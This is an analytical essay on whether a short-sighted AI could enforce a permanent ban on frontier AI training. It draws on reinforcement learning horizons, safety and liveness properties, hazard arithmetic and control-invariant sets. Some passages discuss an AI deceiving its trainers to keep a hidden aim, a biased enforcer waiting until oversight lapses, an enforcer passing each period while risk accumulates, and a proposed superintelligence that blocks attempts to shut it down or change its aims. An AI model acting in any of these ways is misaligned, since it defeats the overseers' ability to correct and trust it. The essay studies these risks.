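# Whether a short-sighted AI could enforce a permanent ban

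## A short-sighted AI as enforcer of a permanent ban

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose only job is to keep a stated prohibition in force. Writers on the governance of advanced AI have proposed such systems since at least 2011, mostly to stop anyone from building an AI that nobody could control. A separate line of work in AI safety favours *myopic* agents, which give no weight to anything beyond the near term. Combining the two in one system would be convenient, but a permanent ban seems to need an enforcer that gives weight to whether the ban still holds in fifty years, which a myopic agent does not do.

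### The ban and its enforcer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide ban on the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. (Superintelligence is AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) The agreement would forbid runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a specialised AI chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research into more capable AI. Violators would first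 face diplomatic pressure and sanctions and then, if necessary, action to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues give all this work to governments, led by the United States and China. Suppose instead that the coalition gives it to one AI system. This enforcer keeps the register of chips, reads the monitoring data, decides which sites to inspect and triggers the agreed response when it finds a forbidden run. Its *overseer*, meaning the people or process that judge its work, might be a council of the treaty powers.

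A *prohibition regime* is the ban together with the inspection, response and upkeep that make it effective. Upkeep is necessary because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that pace, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run just under 10^22 FLOP, small enough to escape monitoring under the original rules, would then yield roughly what a run of 10^24 yields today. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but to the extent that they fail, the enforcer has to keep lowering its thresholds.

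Researchers have proposed giving an AI this kind of job, though neither proposal described here asks for the AI to be short-sighted. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes a superhuman system with the narrow task of keeping world peace. Its duties would include either preventing training runs that might produce rival superintelligences or auditing the results. It would also block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the major powers had agreed on when they built it. Earlier, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a mildly superhuman system with access to worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job.

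Neither Goertzel nor Scher and colleagues ask for a permanent ban. Goertzel's Nanny would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and one premise of his argument is that a permanent constraint on new technology is undesirable. A follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for either delaying superhuman AI or forestalling it "eternally". Recent proposals tend to favor delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from six authors, two of whom had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades.

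The ban guards against permanent loss of human control, and quite possibly extinction, and that harm does not become acceptable after a set date. Scher and colleagues therefore tie the end of the halt to conditions, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (problems in getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend). Nobody knows when those conditions will hold, and a person who doubts that they ever will has a reason to want the ban kept for good. For the enforcer, an open-ended ban is much like a permanent one, because there is no end date by which to wind down inspections. "Permanent" here means that the ban does not lapse by itself, although the people entitled to repeal it can still do so.

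### Reward, episodes and horizons

The reason for wanting a short-sighted enforcer depends on how developers train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, and the training process scores the results with a number called the *reward*, then adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The enforcer's overseer might, for instance, give 1 point for every month without a forbidden run and subtract 100 for a run that the enforcer missed. The agent may end up pursuing something other than reward. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents as a route to safe AI, uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. Saying that an agent "values" or "cares about" an outcome means that the outcome is part of its utility and so affects what it chooses to do, which doesn't imply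 that the agent has feelings.

Rewards have to be added up over some stretch of time, and here a permanent job causes a small mathematical nuisance. An enforcer that earns a point in most months, for ever, collects an infinite total. So does a somewhat worse enforcer, and a plain sum cannot rank one above the other. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, set out the two usual ways round this. One is to cut the activity into *episodes*, each with a definite end, and total the rewards inside each one. With one-month episodes the enforcer's score would start again from zero on the first of every month. The other is to let the activity run on and shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number γ from 0 up to but not including 1, so that the total becomes

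R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a reward that comes a year after the next one counts for 89% of its face value. After ten years it counts for 30%, and after a century for less than a thousandth of one per cent. With γ at 0.5, even a year's delay cuts it to about a fortieth of one per cent.

An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future its objective counts consequences. Discounting gives consequences gradually less weight the later they occur, while an objective that stops at the end of the episode gives no weight to anything after that point. Rose-Hulman uses "myopic" for the extreme case of a discount factor of γ = 0, in which only the next reward matters. Writers on AI safety often use the word more loosely, in a sense that is more useful for discussing an enforcer. In this sense, a *myopic agent*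 cares about everything up to the end of the current episode, perhaps all of it equally, and about nothing beyond.

Designers have two reasons to want a short-sighted enforcer. First, they expect an agent that values the distant future to have more reason to gather power, which would be alarming in a system with the right to inspect every data centre on Earth. Second, a myopic agent will not make sacrifices now for later gains, and much dangerous behaviour involves such sacrifices. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that, when pressed, gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. If the agent discounts by γ from one episode to the next, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, so the agent presses when γ is below 0.1 and otherwise refrains. In the essay, pressing is the desired behaviour because refraining represents deception, in which an AI with a hidden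 aim behaves impeccably during training, sacrificing some progress towards that aim so that its trainers don't change it.

Training might leave the enforcer biased towards one of the treaty powers and inclined to overlook that power's secret training runs. A far-sighted enforcer with this bias might inspect everyone fairly for years and act on the bias only after the overseer stopped checking. A short-sighted one gains nothing by waiting, so its bias would show in the first month, while the overseer could still do something about it.

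But the button can just as well stand for neglect. An agent that takes 1 point now and loses 10 later would also let the chip register go out of date, because updating it takes effort this month and the smuggled chips won't turn up in a training run until next year. The short-sightedness that makes the enforcer easy to catch out is therefore also a reason to doubt that it would keep the ban in force.

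### Three things that "short-term" can mean

Much confusion comes from using one word for the enforcer's term of office, its training episodes and its motives, any one of which can be short while the other two are long. The term of office is how long a system holds the job before the coalition retires or replaces it. The training episode is the period over which training adds up reward. The motive is what the system cares about once it is at work.

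A fixed term limits how long a system holds power, but does not by itself make the system short-sighted. Suppose an enforcer serves for a single year, but its developers trained it on simulated decades of enforcement, and it cares a great deal about whether the ban will hold in a century. It may spend much of its year arranging things for its successors or trying to influence who they are. Goertzel's Nanny is somewhat similar on a longer scale, since it must leave office within 200 years but has aims that cover that whole period and include the handover at the end.

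An enforcer trained on very short episodes, such as one-day inspection exercises, and then deployed with no retirement date could also turn out to care about the ban's distant future or some distant end of its own. Such an aim is a *beyond-episode goal*. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but is not sufficient for it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. Its classification of motives that could lead an AI to behave as training favours includes those of "schemers", which seek something that their influence after training would bring about. A schemer can score well in every exercise, however brief, because good scores help it get deployed.

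The remaining case is an enforcer with short-sighted motives in a permanent post. Each of its training episodes covered a simulated decade, but it learned to deal with each alarm as it came in, because that was enough to score well. A human guard may similarly hold the same post for thirty years and never think past the end of the shift.

Designers who say they want a short-sighted enforcer want one with a short-sighted motive. They can set its term of office and the length of its episodes directly, but they can only hope to bring about the motive.

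### Why the two wishes may conflict

The case that no myopic system can do this job has three premises.

1. Keeping a ban in force for ever is a long-horizon task.
2. Only an agent that values the long run will do a long-horizon task reliably.
3. A myopic agent does not value the long run.

Therefore a myopic agent cannot be relied on to keep the ban.

If the premises are true, a short-sighted AI can't be relied on to enforce a permanent ban, because nothing in its motives holds it to the ban when protecting the ban's future would lower this month's score. The conclusion is about reliability, so it would not be refuted by a short-sighted enforcer that happened to keep the ban for twenty years.

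People dispute Premise 1, even though it sounds obvious. A permanent ban is one that holds every month, and enforcing it for any single month looks like a short task. But the enforcer also has to maintain the ban by addressing falling compute requirements and outdated registers before they lead to violations.

Most of the disagreement concerns premise 2. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, vigorously defends something close to it in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Soares argues that long tasks keep running into obstacles because the world is large and surprising, and that a system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would seldom reach its original one. He concludes that a system that succeeds at such tasks must keep returning to some target. He calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, without making any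 claim about what happens inside the system. By this definition, a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples would count as wanting something. *AGI and Lock-in*, which discusses AI-run institutions that could uphold a weapons ban for millions of years, likewise assumes an institution with a drive to maintain its own dominance.

Soares's thesis is weaker than premise 2 because it asserts a correlation rather than a strict requirement. It is also about steadily steering towards a target, which is not obviously the same as having an objective that counts outcomes decades away. A thermostat, for example, steers for years without any horizon. Opponents of the premise add that the long view may come from outside the agent, for instance from a human manager who gives a short-sighted worker one task after another. Soares also claims that the target a capable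 system ends up pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it on. This should worry anyone who accepts premise 2 and decides to build a far-sighted enforcer, because the enforcer's long-range aim might be something other than the ban.

Premise 3 is true by definition if "myopic" describes the agent's motives. If the word instead describes the agent's training or its term of office, the premise is false, or at best a guess. Even an agent with myopic motives can act in ways that benefit later episodes without valuing them. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that in the button example, an agent might reason that its predecessor thinks just as it does, so if it refrains from pressing the button, its predecessor probably refrained too and spared it the loss of 10 points. It would then leave the button alone solely for the sake of its present score. It matters little whether this counts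 as a problem for premise 3 or for premise 2.

The wish for a myopic enforcer also rests on an assumption outside the three premises, that training in short episodes produces agents without long-range aims. The usual reason given is that training never rewards the agent for anything that happens after the episode, so the agent should not learn to care about it. The assumption is an empirical one that researchers dispute, and it is independent of the argument above. If the argument is sound and the assumption holds, short episodes will give the coalition an enforcer too short-sighted to trust with the ban. If the assumption fails instead, the enforcer may do the job very well, but for long-range reasons of its own that the overseer believes it does not have.

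## Is keeping a ban in force a long-horizon task?

"Long-horizon" can mean that the work goes on for a long time, or that doing it well now requires looking far ahead. Keeping a lighthouse lit may go on forever, but a keeper who cares only about tonight can still light the lamp every night. Choosing where to build the lighthouse takes an afternoon, but a good choice depends on where ships will sail in fifty years. A task's *decision horizon* is how far ahead the agent must look to act well now. Premise 1 counts against a short-sighted enforcer only if enforcement has a long decision horizon.

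But the keeper also needs oil. If ice closes the harbour from December to March, someone has to order the winter's supply in the autumn, so even this job has a decision horizon of several months. Enforcing a ban involves both kinds of work, and how far premise 1 holds depends on how much of that work requires planning ahead, as ordering the oil does.

### A ban as a safety property

Computer science has a pair of terms that fit the lamp-lighting part. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) presents a way to prove that programs running side by side behave correctly, since the possible orders of events are far too many to test. It separates two kinds of requirement. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must eventually happen. ("Safety" here has no special connection with AI safety.) "Nobody ever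 completes a training run above 10^24 FLOP" is a safety property, and "Every country eventually joins the agreement" is a liveness property.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness properties exact. It treats a history as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of histories that satisfy it. Any history that violates a safety property does so by some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. If a laboratory finishes a forbidden run on 3 March 2041, for example, nothing that happens later can make the statement "nobody ever did this" true again. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states, just as a country that has not joined by 2090 may still join in 2091.

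The best argument for dividing permanent enforcement into short tasks is that any breach of the ban must happen in some particular month, so a ban that holds in every month holds forever. Liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, can't be divided this way. For example, the goal that every country eventually joins the ban could go unmet forever without failing in any particular month.

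Lamport's method of proof exploits the same feature. In one of his examples, one process puts messages into a buffer with limited room and another takes them out. The first must never add to a full buffer, and the second must never take from an empty one. Lamport shows that the program starts in an acceptable state and that any single step from an acceptable state leads to another. This proves that the buffer never overflows, however long the program runs, though the proof only examines single steps. By the same reasoning, an enforcer that received the world in an acceptable state each month and passed it on in an acceptable state would keep the ban in force forever. The hard part is deciding what counts as acceptable. Lamport had to attach a detailed condition to each point in the program, and "no forbidden run so far" is too weak a condition for the enforcer, because a breach can become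 unavoidable before it occurs.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. It shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to record whether a read has happened, but it doesn't have to forecast anything. A permanent ban is also a safety property, so this result doesn't rule out enforcing one with such a monitor.

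But the converse does not hold, because such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) attribute this to events that a monitor can see but not prevent. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins. It cannot enforce "a delivery within three time units of every request", because if no delivery comes, the passage of time breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that.

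Much of the threat to a ban on AI training comes from gradual change rather than individual violations. To the extent that the research restrictions fail, better algorithms make harmless hardware dangerous without anyone taking a step that the enforcer could block. The enforcer has to act before the hardware becomes dangerous, and the longer the remedy takes, the earlier it has to start.

The coalition can also rewrite some open-ended duties to suit a short-sighted agent. Schneider notes that adding a maximum waiting time turns a promise of eventual access into a safety property. For example, "inspect every site eventually" is a liveness property, so no month's record could prove that the enforcer had neglected it. Changing the duty to "leave no site uninspected for more than 90 days" makes it a safety property, and a breach would show on the 91st day. The enforcer then has to plan its inspections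 only up to 90 days ahead, but that is still longer than a one-month episode.

### Four jobs with different horizons

Stopping a violation in progress requires the least foresight. The monitoring data show a run approaching the limit, and the enforcer cuts the power or triggers the agreed response. It has to look ahead to the end of the run, which might be hours or months away. An agent that cares only about this month has a direct reason to stop any run that would otherwise finish this month. (Punishing the offenders afterwards, for the sake of later obedience, is a different matter.)

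Detecting a slow secret programme takes a long memory and some foresight. Suppose a government diverts ten H100s a month from its monitored facilities. No single month's discrepancy stands out from ordinary clerical error, but after eight years the government has 960 unregistered chips. To catch this, the enforcer must compare records across years, and it must have kept good records even when they seemed pointless. The decision horizon is the time between noticing a faint clue and recognising the pattern that explains it, which is plausibly several years.

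The need for memory also conflicts with a precaution against changes in an AI's motives. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests frequently resetting AI systems to a well-tested state when their tasks need little accumulated context. For tasks that need years of context, it suggests having other AI systems supervise and retest the one doing the work. An enforcer that was reset every month would lose any suspicions it had begun to form about the missing chips, unless it had written them down for a successor it has no selfish reason to help.

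The enforcer also has to maintain and improve its means of detection, which is its equivalent of ordering oil. If a new sensor network takes three years to build and the present one will wear out in four, the enforcer has to start within a year. As with the outdated chip register, neglect doesn't show at first. The decision horizon is the lead time of the slowest investment plus the time before it brings a benefit.

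Adapting to new technology requires planning furthest ahead, and it is hardest to say how far. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that computing requirements fall to a third of their previous level every year. If that continues and the coalition needs two years to bring smaller groups of chips under monitoring, the enforcer must prepare for training runs that use a ninth of today's computation, or 1/243 if the delay is five years. That decline is foreseeable. An unforeseen change, such as a way of training AI on hardware that nobody monitors, might require a decade of research into new detection methods, begun before anyone was sure that the threat was real.

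One could shorten this horizon by preventing the changes. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution that halts technological progress in general, so that it never meets a situation its original values did not cover. The enforcer could then rely on familiar methods, but it would be enforcing a far wider ban than the coalition wanted. The halt might leave humanity without technology it needed to survive.

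None of these jobs requires planning centuries ahead. The lead times above are guesses, because no such regime exists to check them against, but even generous estimates are only a decade or two. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that an enforcer must weigh consequences without any time limit, but it looks right if it means only that parts of the work need a horizon much longer than a one-month or one-year episode.

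### The arithmetic of "indefinitely"

A series of perfectly run decades would make a permanent ban, but in practice each decade has some chance of failure, and these chances accumulate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) asks why an AI agent that can do an 8-hour task cannot always do a 16-hour one, which looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. He answers that an agent with a 50% chance of completing the first 8 hours has only a 25% chance of completing all 16. In his model, the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same however far the agent has come. Ord found that this roughly fitted the results of early-2025 agents on software and research tasks, and took this as a sign that they seldom recovered from earlier mistakes. Agents have since become much more capable, but a ban that must never be broken still has the structure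 he describes, in which one failed step makes the whole task fail.

Suppose the ban has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting n years is then 0.999ⁿ, or about 90% for a century and 37% for a thousand years. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used the same 0.1% as a yearly allowance for human extinction, and the forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* extends the calculation to longer periods. At that rate, the ban has a 99.3% chance of failing within 5,000 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that under any constant yearly risk, the probability of surviving for ever is exactly zero.

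This changes if the risk falls over time. The calculation is easiest with *hazards*, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as the chance that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe.

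At 0.1% a year, the ban's first century contributes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to the total. If the yearly risk then halves every century, the total over all time is

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2

and the chance that the ban lasts for ever is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The general condition appears in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*: indefinite survival has a positive probability if and only if the total hazard over all time is finite.

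A ban will eventually fail if the yearly risk of its ending falls too slowly. Suppose that risk is half its first-century level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. The yearly risks still add up without limit, so the ban would have about a 47% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, a 24% chance of lasting a million, and no chance of lasting forever. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that when risk falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where t is time, a single entity without backups has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if α is greater than 1.

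A fixed pass mark per period requires none of this. If the overseer approves any year in which the estimated chance of failure was at most 0.1%, the enforcer can pass every year while the ban's chance of surviving falls toward zero. The overseer also couldn't check whether the risk was that low by watching for breaches, because an enforcer with a yearly risk of 0.1% has a 99.0% chance of a decade without a breach, and one with half the risk has a 99.5% chance.

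Assuming a constant risk may be optimistic. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which a number of actors each have some chance of causing a catastrophe. At one particular level of risk, the civilisation has even odds of lasting 600 years if the number of actors stays constant, but only about 190 years if it grows by 1% a year. A ban on AI training faces a similar problem, because a forbidden capability comes within reach of more people each time the computation it requires falls. The risk would therefore rise even if the enforcer did equally good work every year.

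In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, Ord uses *existential security* for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The essay *What is existential security* quotes his worked example, in which humanity would last another 100 centuries on average at a steady risk of 1% per century. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be slightly above 90%. Ord thinks the necessary decline may be easier than it sounds, since some work done now, such as building institutions or understanding the dangers, lowers the risk in many later periods. He adds that the supply of new dangers may be limited, in which case the risk could fall with less effort. Nearly all the benefits of such long-lasting work would come too late to matter to an enforcer that cares only about the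 current year. It would gain as much as anyone if new dangers became rarer, but it can't count on that.

Redundancy is another possible source. Eubanks imagines storing data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year, adding one drive a year and rebuilding those that fail. The data then have about a 29% chance of surviving forever. Sandberg and Armstrong show that even slower growth is enough, and that the number of copies can rise as the logarithm of time. The coalition could likewise slowly add monitors, so that a violation would go unnoticed only if all of them missed it.

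The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect failures with a shared cause to dominate in practice. Ten copies of one AI system would probably all fall for the same trick, so the coalition would need monitors that differ in design. Eubanks thinks that a single system that can't rely on having many copies must keep getting better at predicting its environment. On this view, an enforcer would still have to adapt to new technology, which is the job with the longest horizon.

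In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds little reason to believe the "time of perils" hypothesis, the view that humanity's risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. He argues that greater international unity, for example, could make governments attach at most about twenty times as much importance to reducing the risk, far less than the hypothesis needs. He also finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today, or their successors, will last for millions of years.

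These objections apply most directly to human institutions. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that a single AI-run authority might end the perilous period, but sets the possibility aside because it raises too many separate questions. *AGI and Lock-in* defends that possibility, partly because digital error correction could preserve an institution's aims almost without loss. Error correction would deal with forgetting and corruption in the enforcer's aims, but would not by itself produce better detectors.

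Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk could fall as societies grow richer, because richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. Thorstad criticises an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, arguing that technology rather than consumption causes most of the risk, that safety research can create dangers of its own, and that countries tend to spend too little on protection that benefits everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that his criticism does not apply to their newer model, which treats technology itself as a source of risk. Its favourable result still depends on policy that responds well to the danger.

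Their work also contains a warning for supporters of a permanent ban. If technology stops at a level that carries any risk, the risk persists and a catastrophe is eventually certain. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the related point that an AI pause removes the danger of training stronger models while it lasts, but not the danger from existing models. An AI ban need not stop all technology, and work on detection could continue. But a ban that also froze protective research would make it harder for the enforcer to reduce its own failure rate.

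### Does anyone need literal permanence?

If a ban only has to last for a finite time, the yearly risk of failure doesn't have to keep falling, provided it is low enough. *What is existential security* gives the extreme case of a future that lasts a trillion years with a constant yearly risk of one in 100 trillion, where the total risk is only about 1%. When the total risk is small, the yearly risk a coalition can allow is roughly the total it will tolerate divided by the number of years. To keep the chance of failure over 1,000 years to 1%, it needs a yearly risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times stricter than the 0.1% above. At 0.1%, the chance of failure is about 5% over fifty years and 18% over the 200 years that Goertzel allowed his Nanny. That 18% is also the chance of failure over all time if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century.

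Uncertainty about the yearly risk also raises the chance of lasting a long time. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the Stern Review's figure was at least ten times too high. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, compared with one in 22,000 if it is certain to be 0.1%. Almost all of that 18% comes from the possibility that the lower figure is right.

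The reply is good as far as the infinite sums go. Nobody should reject a short-sighted enforcer merely because its ban would probably fail within a million years, and for any finite span a fixed pass mark can be adequate if it is strict enough. But the enforcer would still need to detect violations and adapt, because algorithms would go on improving during a fifty-year ban, and keeping the yearly risk even constant would require investments that take years to produce results. Giving up literal permanence removes the need for a risk that falls forever, but the enforcer would still have to plan several years ahead.

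If a ban has no end date, the coalition also has no fixed number of years over which to divide the risk it will tolerate. It could choose a number, say 500, and revise it every decade. Someone would then have to decide how much of the tolerable risk each decade may use up, and that decision has a very long horizon. But it comes up rarely, and the coalition doesn't have to leave it to the enforcer.

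## Dividing permanent enforcement into short periods

By Lamport's reasoning, a ban holds permanently if the enforcer succeeds in every period and always leaves an acceptable state for the next. A small example with whole numbers shows how an enforcer can have no breaches and still leave an unacceptable state, and how a coalition could work out which states are acceptable.

### An enforcer with ten units of effort

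Suppose an enforcer has 10 units of effort to spend in each period. In period 1, catching every violator takes 7 units of inspection. This figure, the *need*, never falls, and it rises by 1 each period as violators learn to hide better, unless the enforcer spends 2 units on better detection. If the enforcer ever spends less than the need on inspections, someone completes a forbidden training run.

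If an overseer scores only inspections, the enforcer will spend all 10 units on them. The table compares this with the result of requiring each period to end with a need of 8 or less.

| Period | Need, with all effort on inspections | Need, under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 (first breach) | 8 |

Without the rule, the enforcer catches everyone for four periods and fails in the fifth, when it needs 11 units and has only 10. By period 3, the ban could no longer be saved. The need was then 9, so full inspections left 1 unit, too little for detection work, and the need rose to 10 and then 11. Taking 2 units for detection would have left only 8 for inspections and caused a breach at once. The last chance was in period 2, when 8 units of inspection and 2 of detection would have used exactly the whole budget. An overseer who watches only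 for breaches would see the first sign of trouble in period 5, three periods after that chance.

A *recoverable state* is one from which the enforcer can still keep the ban unbroken for ever. Here, a state is recoverable if its need is 8 or less, because the enforcer has 8 left after detection. At 9 or 10 the state is no longer recoverable, but nothing looks wrong yet because the enforcer can still catch every violator this period.

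Under the rule, the enforcer passes a period only if it catches every violator and leaves the next period with an inspection need of 8 or less. It can spend everything on inspections in period 1, since the need then rises only to 8. From period 2 on, it has to spend 8 units on inspections and 2 on detection, and it has enough units to do so in every period. A short-sighted enforcer has reason to spend on detection without giving any weight to period 5, because neglecting detection reduces its reward in the same period.

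But the overseer had to work out that the limit should be 8. If it had set the limit at 9, the enforcer would have passed periods 1 and 2 and then found in period 3 that it had no way to pass. A limit of 7 would have kept the ban, but a coalition that inherited a need of 8 would have wrongly concluded that it could not save its ban. To set the right limit, the overseer had to know the budget, how fast the need grows and how much of the budget it takes to stop the growth, and then reason about all future periods. The overseer did that reasoning once, in advance, and the enforcer never had to repeat it.

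### The same problem in control theory

Engineers face this problem with machines that must never leave a safe range. A car that enters a bend too fast is still on the track, but no steering or braking will keep it there. In control theory, a set of states is *control invariant* if, from every state in the set, some action keeps the system in the set at the next step. The needs of 8 or less form a control invariant set, but the needs of 10 or less do not, because from 10 the enforcer either lets the need rise to 11 or has a breach. Blanchini (1999), in *Set invariance in control*, surveyed the literature on invariant sets, which engineers were already using in many control problems.

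*Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, an introduction to the subject, contains the result that matters most for a permanent ban, which is that a controller can guarantee its constraints at all times if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set. Short periods are workable because this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, so even a far-sighted enforcer can guarantee the ban only by keeping the world inside such a set.

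The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which finds every state from which a system can satisfy a set of constraints forever. These states make up the *viability kernel*. In the example, the constraint is a need of at most 10, and the kernel is every need of at most 8. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) applies the idea to miniature race cars. Its path planner considers only trajectories that stay in the kernel, so it always has an acceptable plan. Ignoring the other trajectories also makes the planner faster.

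The race cars use *receding-horizon control*, in which the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from where it ends up. This is a fair model of an enforcer with limited foresight. Suppose the enforcer plans three periods at a time, avoids any breach within the plan and otherwise prefers inspections. In period 2 it can put everything into inspections, because needs of 8, 9 and 10 are within its budget. In period 3 it faces needs of 9, 10 and 11 and finds no plan that avoids a breach. The three-period enforcer therefore lacks *recursive feasibility*, the guarantee that a controller with a workable plan at the start will have one at every later step.

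Looking four periods ahead would be enough here. In period 2 the enforcer would see the breach coming in period 5 and invest in detection, and it would do the same in every later period. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) confirms that a long enough horizon guarantees recursive feasibility, but also that in general nobody can know how long is enough.

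The alternative is a *terminal constraint*, which requires every plan to end inside a chosen set of states. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that if the set is control invariant, meaning that some allowed action can always keep the system inside it, then a controller that starts with a workable plan will always have one. This property is called recursive feasibility. It holds because at each step the controller can keep the rest of its old plan and add one more action that stays inside the set. A 2000 survey by the control engineer David Mayne and colleagues helped make terminal constraints a standard part of the method. With the constraint "end with a need of 8 or less", the enforcer can shorten its horizon from four periods to one and keep the ban just as well.

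A simple limit lets the enforcer go right up to the edge, where a small error would be fatal. *Barrier functions* control how fast it may get there. A barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. For the enforcer, h can be 8 minus the need. The rule for each period is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × h(current state)

for some number a between 0 and 1. The rule compares only the beginning and end of one period, yet it protects all of them. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) gives the short proof: after k periods, h is at least (1 − a)ᵏ times its starting value, which is never negative if the starting value isn't.

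Smaller values of a keep the system further from the limit, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, while a = 1 leaves only the plain limit of 8. Suppose the enforcer can buy detection in fractions, so that 1 unit halves the growth of the need. With a = 0.5, the need may go from 7 to 7.5, then 7.75, then 7.875 and so on without ever reaching 8, and the enforcer can afford every step. If it can only buy detection 2 units at a time, it has to start buying in period 1 and keep the need at 7.

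*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* also proves that a system that starts outside the safe set and obeys the rule will move back towards it. This result doesn't apply to a coalition that started late, because the proof assumes that an action satisfying the rule exists in every state. At a need of 9, h is −1, and with a = 0.5 the enforcer would have to bring the need down to 8.5, which is impossible because nothing lowers the need.

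### When nobody knows which states are recoverable

Recoverable states are harder to find in some systems than in others. The title *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (Fiacchini and Alamir, 2017) is a fair description for linear systems with known equations, in which effects are proportional to causes. For nonlinear systems, *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* calls such sets extremely challenging, if not impossible, to compute. According to *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing*, designers of self-driving cars often leave out terminal constraints for this reason. Their cars at least obey known physics, whereas nobody has equations for how governments and smugglers respond to chip inspections.

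A designer who can't find the whole kernel can use a small part of it that is obviously safe. In receding-horizon control, this often means requiring every plan to end in a state of rest. For example, a car that can always stop within its planned path doesn't need to know about every bend in the road. A ban on AI training might similarly require every large cluster of AI chips to be switched off at the end of each period, with inspectors there to confirm it. But a controller restricted in this way works from far fewer starting states, and a coalition that wanted to keep using existing AI would be unlikely to accept the interruptions.

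Surprises make the problem worse. Suppose that a research breakthrough can raise the need by 1, whatever the enforcer spends on detection. If the enforcer used up its slack in period 1 and the need is now 8, a breakthrough would raise it to 9 and end the ban. If the enforcer had spent on detection from the start, the need would rise from 7 to 8, and the ban would survive that breakthrough but not a second. If a breakthrough could come in every period, no state would be recoverable, because nothing lowers the need.

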